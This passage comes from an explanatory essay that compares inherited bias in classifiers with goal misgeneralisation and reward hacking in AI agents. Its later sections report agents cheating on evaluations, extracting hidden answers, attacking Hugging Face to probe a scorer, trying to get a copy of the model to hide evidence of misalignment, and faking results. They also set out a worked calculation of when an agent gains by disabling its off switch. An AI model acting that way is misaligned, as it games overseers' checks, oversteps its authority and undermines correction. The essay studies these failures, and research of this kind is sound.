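where FPR is the false positive rate, p is the proportion of the group who are rearrested (the base rate), PPV is the proportion of high-risk marks that prove correct, and TPR is the proportion of rearrested people whom the score had marked as high risk. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are a score that never marks anyone wrongly and one that never marks anyone correctly.

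Chouldechova (2017) derived this relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores with many levels in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Even a developer with perfect records would have to choose which measure to satisfy, so unequal false positive rates alone cannot establish that a classifier has inherited anyone's prejudice.

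The records in this case were imperfect because rearrest is a proxy label for committing another crime. Suppose 40 per cent of the people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend. If the police catch three quarters of the reoffenders in one and half in the other, the rearrest rates will be 30 and 20 per cent. A score that predicts rearrest accurately will rate people in the first neighbourhood as more dangerous, and arrest records will seem to confirm it.

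The disagreement over COMPAS is therefore partly about which measure of fairness to use and partly about how much of the recorded difference in reoffending between groups comes from policing. Even with perfect labels, the choice between fairness measures would remain if the groups reoffended at different rates. The effect of policing is an empirical question, but rearrest data cannot answer it because they omit crimes for which nobody was arrested. ProPublica found a disparity in errors but did not trace it to faulty labels.

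### Offensive tweets

Researchers have sometimes been able to test the raters. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined tweets that people had labelled as offensive or harmless, which developers used to train filters for abusive language. Tweets in the African American English dialect were more likely to be labelled offensive. Classifiers trained on these labels learned the association and were up to twice as likely to flag tweets by African Americans as tweets by other people.

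To test whether the tweets really differed in how offensive they were, Sap and colleagues asked people to label tweets and told some raters each tweet's probable dialect or its author's probable race. Those raters were less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive. The wording was the same, so at least some of the offensive labels resulted from raters not having this information about the speaker.

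The experiment is much more direct evidence of faulty labels than a comparison of error rates could be. Still, neither set of raters' labels is certain to be correct, because whether a remark is offensive depends partly on who says it to whom. The raters were also not necessarily hostile to African Americans. Someone who doesn't know how a word is used in a dialect can mislabel it in good faith, and the classifier will learn the same pattern from their labels as from a bigot's.

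### Hiring tools

Amazon's recruiting software is probably the best-known example of software learning to discriminate from old records, but the evidence is thinner than its fame suggests. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that a team at the company had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The programs had learned from CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. They marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the programs neutral towards those terms, but this did not guarantee that the programs would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

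Reuters relied on anonymous sources familiar with the project. Their account fits what is known about how classifiers learn, but nobody has published the data or an experiment with different labels, so it is hard to say whether the main fault was the small number of women in the records or the way Amazon had treated the women who did apply. The tool is at best a borderline example of a deployed system, because Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, although Reuters reported that they had looked at its recommendations.

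Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its screening tools. He alleges that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In May 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could ask to join. Her ruling concerned whether these applicants had enough in common to bring the claim together. It did not decide whether the software puts older people at a disadvantage or whether any disadvantage came from training data.

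A rejected applicant cannot easily find out whether a hiring tool produces a disparity or why. Mobley knows his own results, but he needs those of many other applicants to establish a disparity, and he would need to know what the tools were trained to predict to explain it. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that hiring algorithms often predict employers' decisions or supervisors' ratings, but outsiders do not know whether Workday's do. Researchers can at least measure disparities in some systems by submitting matched CVs, as they now do with language models.

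### Face matching by British police

British police use facial recognition software that has a well-measured disparity without an established cause. Forces search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody, to identify suspects from CCTV, phone footage and social media. They make about 25,000 searches a month. The software scores each stored photograph for similarity to the suspect's face and returns those that score above a threshold. With a higher threshold, it returns fewer innocent people but misses more of the people the police are looking for.

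In December 2025 the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the Cognitec software that the database uses. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. In some searches, the collection included a photograph of the volunteer. In others it did not, so any photograph the software returned was a false positive.

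| Threshold | Correct matches, all subjects | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.8 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody else almost 10 per cent of the time, against 0.1 per cent for a white woman and 0.4 per cent for a Black man. The figure for Black women is imprecise because it is based on only 60 volunteers, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software correctly matched 97.9 per cent of Asian subjects, 91.3 per cent of white subjects and 86.9 per cent of Black subjects. The stricter setting therefore removed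 the disparity in false positives but exposed one in missed matches. The consequences differ, because a missed match may let an offender escape, while a false positive can make an innocent person a suspect.

That innocent person is somebody in the database, usually from the same group as the suspect, so the harm also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated the effect at a threshold of 0.7. If searches matched the ethnicity and sex of people arrested in England and Wales, Black women would make up 9 per cent of the wrong people at the top of the list, although they account for only about 1 per cent of the arrests it used. If the police searched equally often for every group, Black women would make up 37 per cent. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people the police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

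Neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs would disclose which threshold the police use, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test states that, at the operational setting, the software finds more than 99 per cent of people who are in the collection. In the laboratory's results, the rate is 97.4 per cent at a threshold of 0.85 and reaches 99 per cent only when the threshold is lowered to about 0.8. This suggests that the police setting is no stricter than 0.8, where the large disparities appear.

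Police chiefs had known about the problem for more than a year. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs learned of it in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The chiefs reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Internal documents showed that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. DESIblitz quoted the police chiefs' lead for the database as saying that they had gone back to the old threshold to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

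The fall from 56 to 14 per cent does not show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, moving from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct matches by only about 7 percentage points. Either many of the lost results were the wrong people, or real suspects' photographs are so much worse than the volunteers' that correct matches often score poorly. The second possibility is serious because most of the test photographs were sharp and well framed. To settle the question, the police would need to know how many of the earlier matches had proved correct, which the published figures do not include.

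The Home Office relies on people to catch the software's mistakes. A trained operator and an investigator must both inspect a possible match, and they are supposed to look for other evidence before acting on it. In 2026 the police inspectorate found that investigators did not always do so. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, roughly a third of officers did not know that a match does not count as legal evidence of identification. The inspectors could not establish whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

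#### What caused the difference?

The laboratory's collection contained about 30,000 photographs of each combination of sex and ethnicity, so the disparity did not arise because some groups had more photographs, and therefore more potential lookalikes, in the database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found a range of thresholds at which the planned replacement algorithm made no mistakes on the same images, for any group. The disparity was therefore not an unavoidable result of these photographs or the people in them.

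The remaining explanation is something about the Cognitec software, which could be the training data, the design of the model or how developers adjusted it. The police also use an old version, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that later upgrades had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). In the remarks Biometric Update reported, the company did not explain what had caused the bias. Too few dark-skinned faces in the training data would be a plausible cause, by analogy with the poor performance of ImageNet-trained classifiers on photographs from Pakistan and India. Nobody has shown this for the police software, though, and the large gap between Black women and Black men would also need an explanation.

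The replacement's perfect score also has limits. Outside the best range of thresholds, the National Physical Laboratory found differences between groups. At a threshold strict enough to lose 5 per cent of correct matches, the software recognised 95.3 per cent of Black men but only 90.2 per cent of Black women. The best range may also be different for the poorer images that police often have. The Home Office had planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. When the inspectors reported later that year, the police were still using the old algorithm, and the campaign group Big Brother Watch complained about this. The inspectors recommended introducing the new national system by December 2027.

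#### The opposite pattern in Essex

Essex Police used different software, made by Corsight, for live recognition. Cameras on police vans scan passers-by, and the software compares their faces with a watchlist. The force commissioned University of Cambridge researchers to test the system with 188 actors, who walked past working cameras in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system recognised about half of the people on the watchlist. It was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others, and men than women.

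In the Cognitec test at its strictest setting, the software missed Black people more often. The Essex system missed them less often, so a Black person on the watchlist was more likely to be caught than a white person on the watchlist who walked past the same van. This kind of disparity can exist even if the system never accuses an innocent person. The Essex system misidentified six people, four of whom were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. If every participant had been equally likely to be misidentified, the chance that four or more of the six would be Black was about 4 per cent. That is some evidence of a bias in false positives, but six cases are too few to measure its size.

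Wilding and Booth mention overtraining on Black faces as a possible cause, but this remains a conjecture. It would be almost the reverse of the usual complaint about missing data. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the National Physical Laboratory's own test of the Corsight software also found the highest rate of correct matches for Black men, at 94 per cent, and the lowest for white men, at 86 per cent. That difference was not statistically significant. Essex Police paused its deployments, worked with the supplier on the software and revised its procedures. In 2026 it said it was confident enough to resume.

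The results from Essex and the national database suggest that which group face recognition fails more often depends on the software, the threshold and the type of mistake. They are also a reason to doubt explanations of a particular system's errors that start from a general claim about biased data.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems before it deployed anything. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation for fraud or error. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how officials tried to follow the usual advice on responsible AI by choosing a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, leaving out nationality and gender, consulting outside experts and testing the results for bias.

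The first version still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. It had learned from the results of past investigations, which covered only people the city had decided to investigate. The team then reweighted the training data, giving some examples more influence on the loss and others less. In their tests, this largely removed the difference by nationality.

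In 2023 Amsterdam tried the model on real applications for about three months. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more people than the city's caseworkers did, but was no better at finding cases that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the project that November.

The disparity in Amsterdam clearly changed direction, but the cause is less clear. The first bias shrank when the team changed how much each training example counted, which suggests that the composition of the data contributed to it. This does not establish whether earlier investigators were prejudiced, because a sample can be unrepresentative for many other reasons. The second bias may have appeared because new applicants differed from the people the city had previously investigated. If so, the team had balanced the model's errors for a different population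 from the one the model was used on.

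## How do AI goals go wrong when the data carry no prejudice?

The disputes over deployed classifiers all concern records about people. An agent that learns to play a video game uses no such records, so it can't inherit prejudice from them, but it can still become very good at something its designers never wanted.

### A boat race and a coin

CoastRunners is a boat racing game in which players try to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but it gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on this score, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along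 the track, its average score was about 20 per cent higher than human players achieved.

The people who chose the objective misspecified it. Their mistake had nothing to do with prejudice, and the record wasn't false either, since the game counted every target correctly. OpenAI suggested that an agent trained to imitate people would have tried to finish the race, because nearly all human players do. In this case, more data from people would have helped.

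In the CoinRun experiment, even the reward was correct. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agents still ran there when the researchers moved the coin to random places. The game generates its levels automatically, so an agent cannot do well by memorising them. The researchers counted failures from lack of skill, where the agent died or got stuck, separately from cases where it skilfully pursued the wrong goal, missing the coin and reaching the end.

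Counting coins alone would have been misleading, because an agent that runs to the right picks up many of them by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that repeated the experiment, trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it learned to avoid monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues allowed for accidents by estimating how often an agent would pick up a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the coin less often than this estimate implied, so they may not have ignored it completely.

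When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably in testing. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and it learned to collect them wherever they were.

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training has to be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in new situations, and some other goal has to coincide with the intended one in training but diverge from it later. Most real tasks probably meet both conditions. Which goal the agent learns then depends on which is easier to learn with the training method used. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, and nothing in its training indicated whether it should look for the colour or the shape. When the researchers then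 gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

The unintended goal can also be a means to the intended one. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were now useless.

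An AI can learn the wrong goal even when every label is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels, which are always right. The agent could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These two goals produce the same answers throughout training and differ only on code that would fool the engineer. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict which goal an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this question by training agents to pursue one object, or two objects in succession, and trying to predict their preferences in new environments.

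### Cheating in 2026

The agents in these experiments were small and their worlds were simple. By 2026 there was plenty of evidence of similar failures in agents based on large language models, which can use tools and write programs. Training often rewards these agents for work that passes an automatic check. If an agent can pass the check without doing the work, training can reinforce that behavior too. When people check the work, their errors can have the same effect.

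METR (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran into this problem when it tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

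| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

When METR left out the cheating, it had no data for several informative long tasks. It did not consider any of the three figures robust, and it believed, based on other evidence, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. An automatic test that did not detect the cheating would have scored the model as in the bottom row, as would a training process that relied on that test.

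*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) compared nine agents on ten kinds of task that offered a chance to cheat. In one, the agent competes in a tournament to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken. The image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. Noticing this does not count as cheating, but trying to read the file does. Average cheating scores across the ten kinds of task ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. On a smaller set of matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted opportunities than three newer models, and took fewer of those they found. This fits the idea that more capable agents cheat more, although developers also changed a good deal about training between the older and newer models.

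Agents can also start cheating without a teammate's example to copy. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Most agents who saw a cheat labelled as rejected copied it anyway. These models had learned from human writing, which often describes cheating, so CoinRun remains the clearer evidence that goals can go wrong without any fault in human data.

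Rewarding honesty directly can fail as well. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic undid a training run in which agents had learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The developers presumably wanted accurate statements, but adding caveats could raise whatever score they used.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had taken part. Many of them had been given impossible tasks by mistake and looked for another way to get a passing score. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They believed it would check whether they had succeeded by the intended method, and they went to great lengths to get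 round this check, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented it. Because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, the investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which route led to these failures because, as with CoinRun, only the details of the rewards could show it. If OpenAI's training rewarded agents for gaming their tests, the objective was misspecified. If the tests in training were sound but the agents learned to pursue a passing score instead of a finished task, the failure was goal misgeneralisation.

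### From a wrong goal to resisting correction

Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that lacks skill can cause only accidents, while one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. It can do so because it adapts, so blocking one route to the wrong goal may only lead it to find another. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned to reach the right-hand end of levels it had never seen, not just to repeat a fixed sequence of jumps. If someone put another pit in its path, it would probably jump over that too.

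Money, computing power, information and time would help an agent achieve many different goals. So would avoiding correction, because an agent that people switch off or retrain will probably not achieve the goal it has now. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, since agents with very different final goals would converge on the same means.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose an agent scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise. It will finish if nobody stops it, but there is a 30 per cent chance that an overseer will switch it off. It could disable the switch first, but the effort would reduce its chance of finishing by 10 percentage points. Leaving the switch alone gives it an expected score of 0.7, and disabling it gives 0.9. If s is the chance that someone stops the agent and k is the cost of preventing this, disabling the switch gives a higher score whenever

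1 − k > 1 − s, or k < s

The inequality does not include the task, so the argument is meant to apply to many goals. Designers could deduct points for touching the switch, and any deduction above 0.2 would be enough here. But they would have to specify the penalty correctly, and the agent would have to generalise it as they intended. The boat race is an example of faulty specification, and CoinRun is an example of faulty generalisation.

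The calculation also assumes that the agent knows about the switch, can predict what will happen if someone uses it, and can disable it. None of this was true of the boat-race agent, whose environment contained boats and targets but no researchers. A system with a wrong goal therefore resists correction only if it also has some understanding of its own situation. METR saw substantial signs of such understanding in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about METR's test environment. OpenAI also reported incidents to METR, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

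A biased classifier does not behave differently once people discover its bias. The American health algorithm went on calculating scores as before when researchers found its bias, and it did not resist when they and the manufacturer tried a better label. People can resist correcting a classifier, as British police forces did when they complained about a stricter face-matching threshold. Feedback can also increase a classifier's errors, but that depends on how people use its predictions, and it would happen whether or not anyone had found the fault.

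### Do these systems really have goals?

Sceptics can object that "goal" is too grand a word for what these systems have. Langosco and colleagues tried to make it testable by comparing two explanations of a system's path through its environment. Either the system is an "agent" that optimises some reward, or it is a "device" that follows a rule without optimising anything. Each explanation gives the observed path τ a probability:

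p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum runs over possible rewards R and the second over possible devices d, and η is how plausible each one was beforehand. If the agent explanation makes the path more probable, but the system earns little of the intended reward, this counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, one system kept going to the place where its target used to be, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. Another had memorised a route and got lost when it started somewhere else, and the test gave a probability of about 0.07 that it was an agent.

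Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in complex environments and does not naturally accommodate groups of agents. It would therefore help little with hundreds of language-model agents attacking a company together.

Another of their results supports the sceptics. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an "actor" that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward would follow. The researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable. The critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, but the actor moved the agent through the wall all 114 times the agent reached it. The two parts had learned different goals, so "move right" is a better description of the agent's behaviour than of a goal held by the whole agent.

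The evidence from language models is also mixed. After several of its designs for a protein had failed, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submitted designs, then opened the file in its next step. Phan and colleagues found that Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6 per cent of cases with its developer's own agent software and 96.6 per cent with a general-purpose alternative. A settled goal would probably depend less on the software around the model.

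This objection doesn't matter for much of the harm, because the boat goes in circles and the company suffers an attack whether or not the system has a goal in any deeper sense. But the argument about the off switch does depend on the system having a stable goal, since an agent gains by protecting its goal only if it would still be pursuing that goal later. The evidence that current models have such stable goals is much weaker than the evidence that they cheat.

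Another complaint is that researchers design tests that practically encourage cheating, and Phan and colleagues partly agree. An earlier chess test had asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, which left it unclear whether they could use a chess program. When the researchers changed one sentence to ask agents to demonstrate their ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. But unclear instructions do not fully explain the cheating. Adding "Don't cheat!" to prompts could reduce it substantially but did not reliably prevent it, and agents that suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less.

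Some evidence also comes from outside specially designed tests. In assessing AI companies' internal agents, METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations and relied more on incidents and on cheating in ordinary evaluations. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to appear to have finished. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Some of these began in tests, as the Hugging Face attack did, but the target of that attack was a real company.

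The sceptics have a stronger case about takeover. In the same progress report, which covers March to June 2026, METR said it was not aware of any agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face attack came later, but it too seems to have been about a score. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", with agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months as capabilities improved.

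One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful for that. This explanation is close to what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, so it is a weaker objection than it may seem.

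The theory may still be too weak to support a forecast of catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the usual case for existential risk needs a strong version of the theory, which neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish. An agent that would do slightly better with more computing power need not disempower humanity to get it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly accepts that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts how much this helps to predict behaviour, because we cannot always tell which options would give an agent more power without knowing its goals. Tarsney thinks the theory predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Current agents are nowhere near that position, so their behaviour is a poor test of the case that worries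 people most.

Developers may also be able to train the cheating away. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward in only 0.8 per cent of cases, against 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But METR had earlier said that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was reassuring in one respect, because it was open enough for people to catch. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. A rate of 0.8 per cent could therefore come from an honest model or from one that is good at hiding its cheating.

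## Is a biased label a kind of misspecified objective?

The American health algorithm ranked patients by cost, and OpenAI's boat went in circles to score points. Each did well on a badly chosen measure. Researchers usually discuss the health algorithm as a case of bias and the boat as a case of goal failure, but some argue that the two are the same problem, because a label is part of a system's objective.

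### Labels as part of the objective

It is natural to think of the objective as the formula for the penalty, and of the data as something separate that the system learns from. But training reduces an average of penalties over examples:

J(f) = E_(x,y)∼D [ℓ(f(x), y)]

The symbols f, ℓ, x and y mean the same as in the earlier loss formula. D is the distribution that supplies the examples, and E is the average over D. Changing D can change J, just as changing ℓ can. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) build a theory of alignment on this point in *Alignment via Generalization*. They define the alignment problem as the gap between what people truly want and the proxy used for learning, which consists of a loss function and a data distribution. The effective objective therefore consists of the penalty, the labels and the sample.

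The fault in prejudiced labels could have been in the penalty instead, as an example can show. The raters wrongly rejected 30 per cent of the suitable applicants in one group and made no other mistakes. If the penalty is 1 for disagreeing with a label and 0 for agreeing, a classifier that accepts suitable applicants from this group will disagree with their labels 30 per cent of the time, so its average penalty on them is 0.3.

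| Decision about an applicant in this group | Penalty with correct labels | Average penalty with the raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a suitable person | 0 | 0.3 |
| Reject a suitable person | 1 | 0.7 |
| Accept an unsuitable person | 1 | 1 |
| Reject an unsuitable person | 0 | 0 |

If 60 per cent of these applicants are suitable, accepting everyone gives a lower average penalty than rejecting everyone when the labels are correct, but the reverse is true with the raters' labels.

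Now imagine a firm with perfect labels whose programmer typed the right-hand column into the code as the penalties for this group. With enough data, this firm would end up with the same classifier as the firm with the prejudiced raters. The same is true of smoother penalties. If b is the proportion of suitable people whom the raters reject, their labels have the same effect as correct labels with the penalty for a suitable person changed to

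ℓ′(f(x), 1) = (1 − b) ℓ(f(x), 1) + b ℓ(f(x), 0)

Anyone who read the programmer's code would say he had misspecified the objective. The other firm's objective contains the same numbers, so it seems misspecified too, even though the numbers came from the firm's records.

### The case for a single problem

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing reward functions to contracts. A seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday makes no provision for a hurricane that destroys the crop. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, and some terms cost too much to draft or are impossible to enforce. Developers have the same difficulties with rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider misspecification routine and largely unavoidable. In their view, an AI is misaligned whenever it acts on a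 reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant people. They call fairness and bias "fundamentally alignment problems" because researchers in that field try to make algorithms follow complex human goals, such as choosing employees by ability and not by gender or race.

The health algorithm fits this analysis well because its developer wanted one thing and specified another that was easier to measure. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, treat such mismeasured proxies as a distinct mechanism of bias, harder to detect than the others in the literature. The title of their paper on racial bias adapts that of a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr about organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another.

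Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) covers both the COMPAS dispute and agents trained by reinforcement learning. In an interview published as *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), he said he had started with a hunch that research on AI safety and research on fairness were "really part of the same project", which was to make machine-learning systems do what we want. He thought this applied equally to a parole classifier with six parameters and a language model with 100 billion. About half the people he spoke to disagreed. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was an early supporter and thought the problems were closely related even at a technical level. Christian's impression in 2021 was that more people had adopted his view than had abandoned it.

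LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, borrows from economics the idea of a principal who delegates a task to an agent. Misalignment can arise because the system's objective is not what people wanted, because people cannot observe or verify what the system is doing, or because the people affected want different things. LaCroix treats data sets, like objective functions, as proxies, and argues that a model cannot distinguish a proxy from the task it stands for. The main example is predictive policing, where the stated aim is to reduce crime but the models are trained on arrest data. LaCroix therefore treats biased arrest data as a case of a misspecified objective.

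These definitions of misalignment are very broad. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's also covers systems that resist being switched off and the difficulty of combining many people's preferences. Two problems can both fit such a definition but have very different causes and remedies. The comparison of labels and penalties is better evidence, because it concerns the mechanism and implies that the two firms will have the same classifier. But it applies only to wrong labels, and data can be faulty in other ways. Christian gave an example in Literary Hub's *How Can Machines Learn Human Values?*. Researchers built a collection of faces, Labeled Faces in the Wild, from news photographs and their captions, without any ill will. It had twice as many pictures of George W. Bush as of all Black women combined. This fault in the sample would remain even if every caption were correct.

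### Incompetence and misdirected competence

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, argue against treating alignment as one problem. They find three aims in the literature. Some researchers want systems that reliably do the tasks people give them, others want systems that do not create or worsen harmful social trends, and others want to prevent an AI takeover. They argue that these concerns differ partly in the source of the harm, which can be incompetence, where a system is bad at some set of tasks, or misdirected competence, where it is very good at some set of tasks. Takeover always involves misdirected competence. Social harms can be of either kind, but Jha and colleagues classify biased predictive policing as incompetence, because models learn shallow or biased associations from their data or because the task is practically impossible.

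If they are right, a system with inherited bias is often not good enough at its job, which is almost the opposite of goal failure, where a system is too good at pursuing the wrong goal.

The health algorithm doesn't fit this view well, because it was good at predicting costs. Mullainathan's slides for a talk, *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, list this under the heading "Where is algorithm going right?" A more competent version would have predicted costs even better and still ranked Black patients below equally sick White ones.

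The algorithm was incompetent at finding sick people, as Jha and colleagues could reply, but the CoinRun agent was equally incompetent at finding coins. Because both of their definitions refer to "some set of tasks", almost any failure can count as either kind, depending on which task one picks. The distinction is more useful if the task is always the one the system was trained on, since further training would improve performance on that task. By this standard, the health algorithm is a clear case of misdirected competence, like the boat.

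By the same standard, LaCroix seems to describe predictive policing better than Jha and colleagues do, at least where the models predict arrests accurately. Jha and colleagues' description suits the ImageNet classifiers, which did worse on photographs from some countries and so were failing at the task they were trained to do. Jha and colleagues use one term, "training data conservatism", for harms from data that are biased, unrepresentative or unreliable. This groups wrong labels with the omission of people from the data, although wrong labels can mislead even a competent learner, while omitting people usually makes the learner less competent.

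Jha and colleagues also argue that no single ideal of alignment can exist, because a measure that serves one aim can damage another. For example, training a language model to make fewer false statements might reduce misinformation, but people worried about takeover may object to anything that makes the model more capable. Aims that conflict can still have something in common, however. Engineers trade a bridge's strength against its lightness, though a good bridge needs both. The argument also concerns what people want from AI, so it leaves open whether bias and wrong goals arise in the same way.

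A 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite work from their own field. Jha and colleagues point out that citation patterns like these can show that two communities are separate, but not whether the ideals behind them conflict.

### Wrong labels and wrong lessons

Two questions separate the cases more cleanly than competence does: whether the labels or rewards matched what the designers wanted, and whether the system, once in use, still does what those labels or rewards reinforced.

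| | System does what the labels rewarded | System departs from what the labels rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels match the designers' intention** | A theorem prover, rewarded by a sound proof checker, produces valid proofs | The CoinRun agent, correctly rewarded for coins, runs past them |
| **Labels do not match the designers' intention** | The health algorithm accurately predicts cost instead of need | A driving model copies people who roll through stop signs, and is also worse than they are at avoiding rare hazards |

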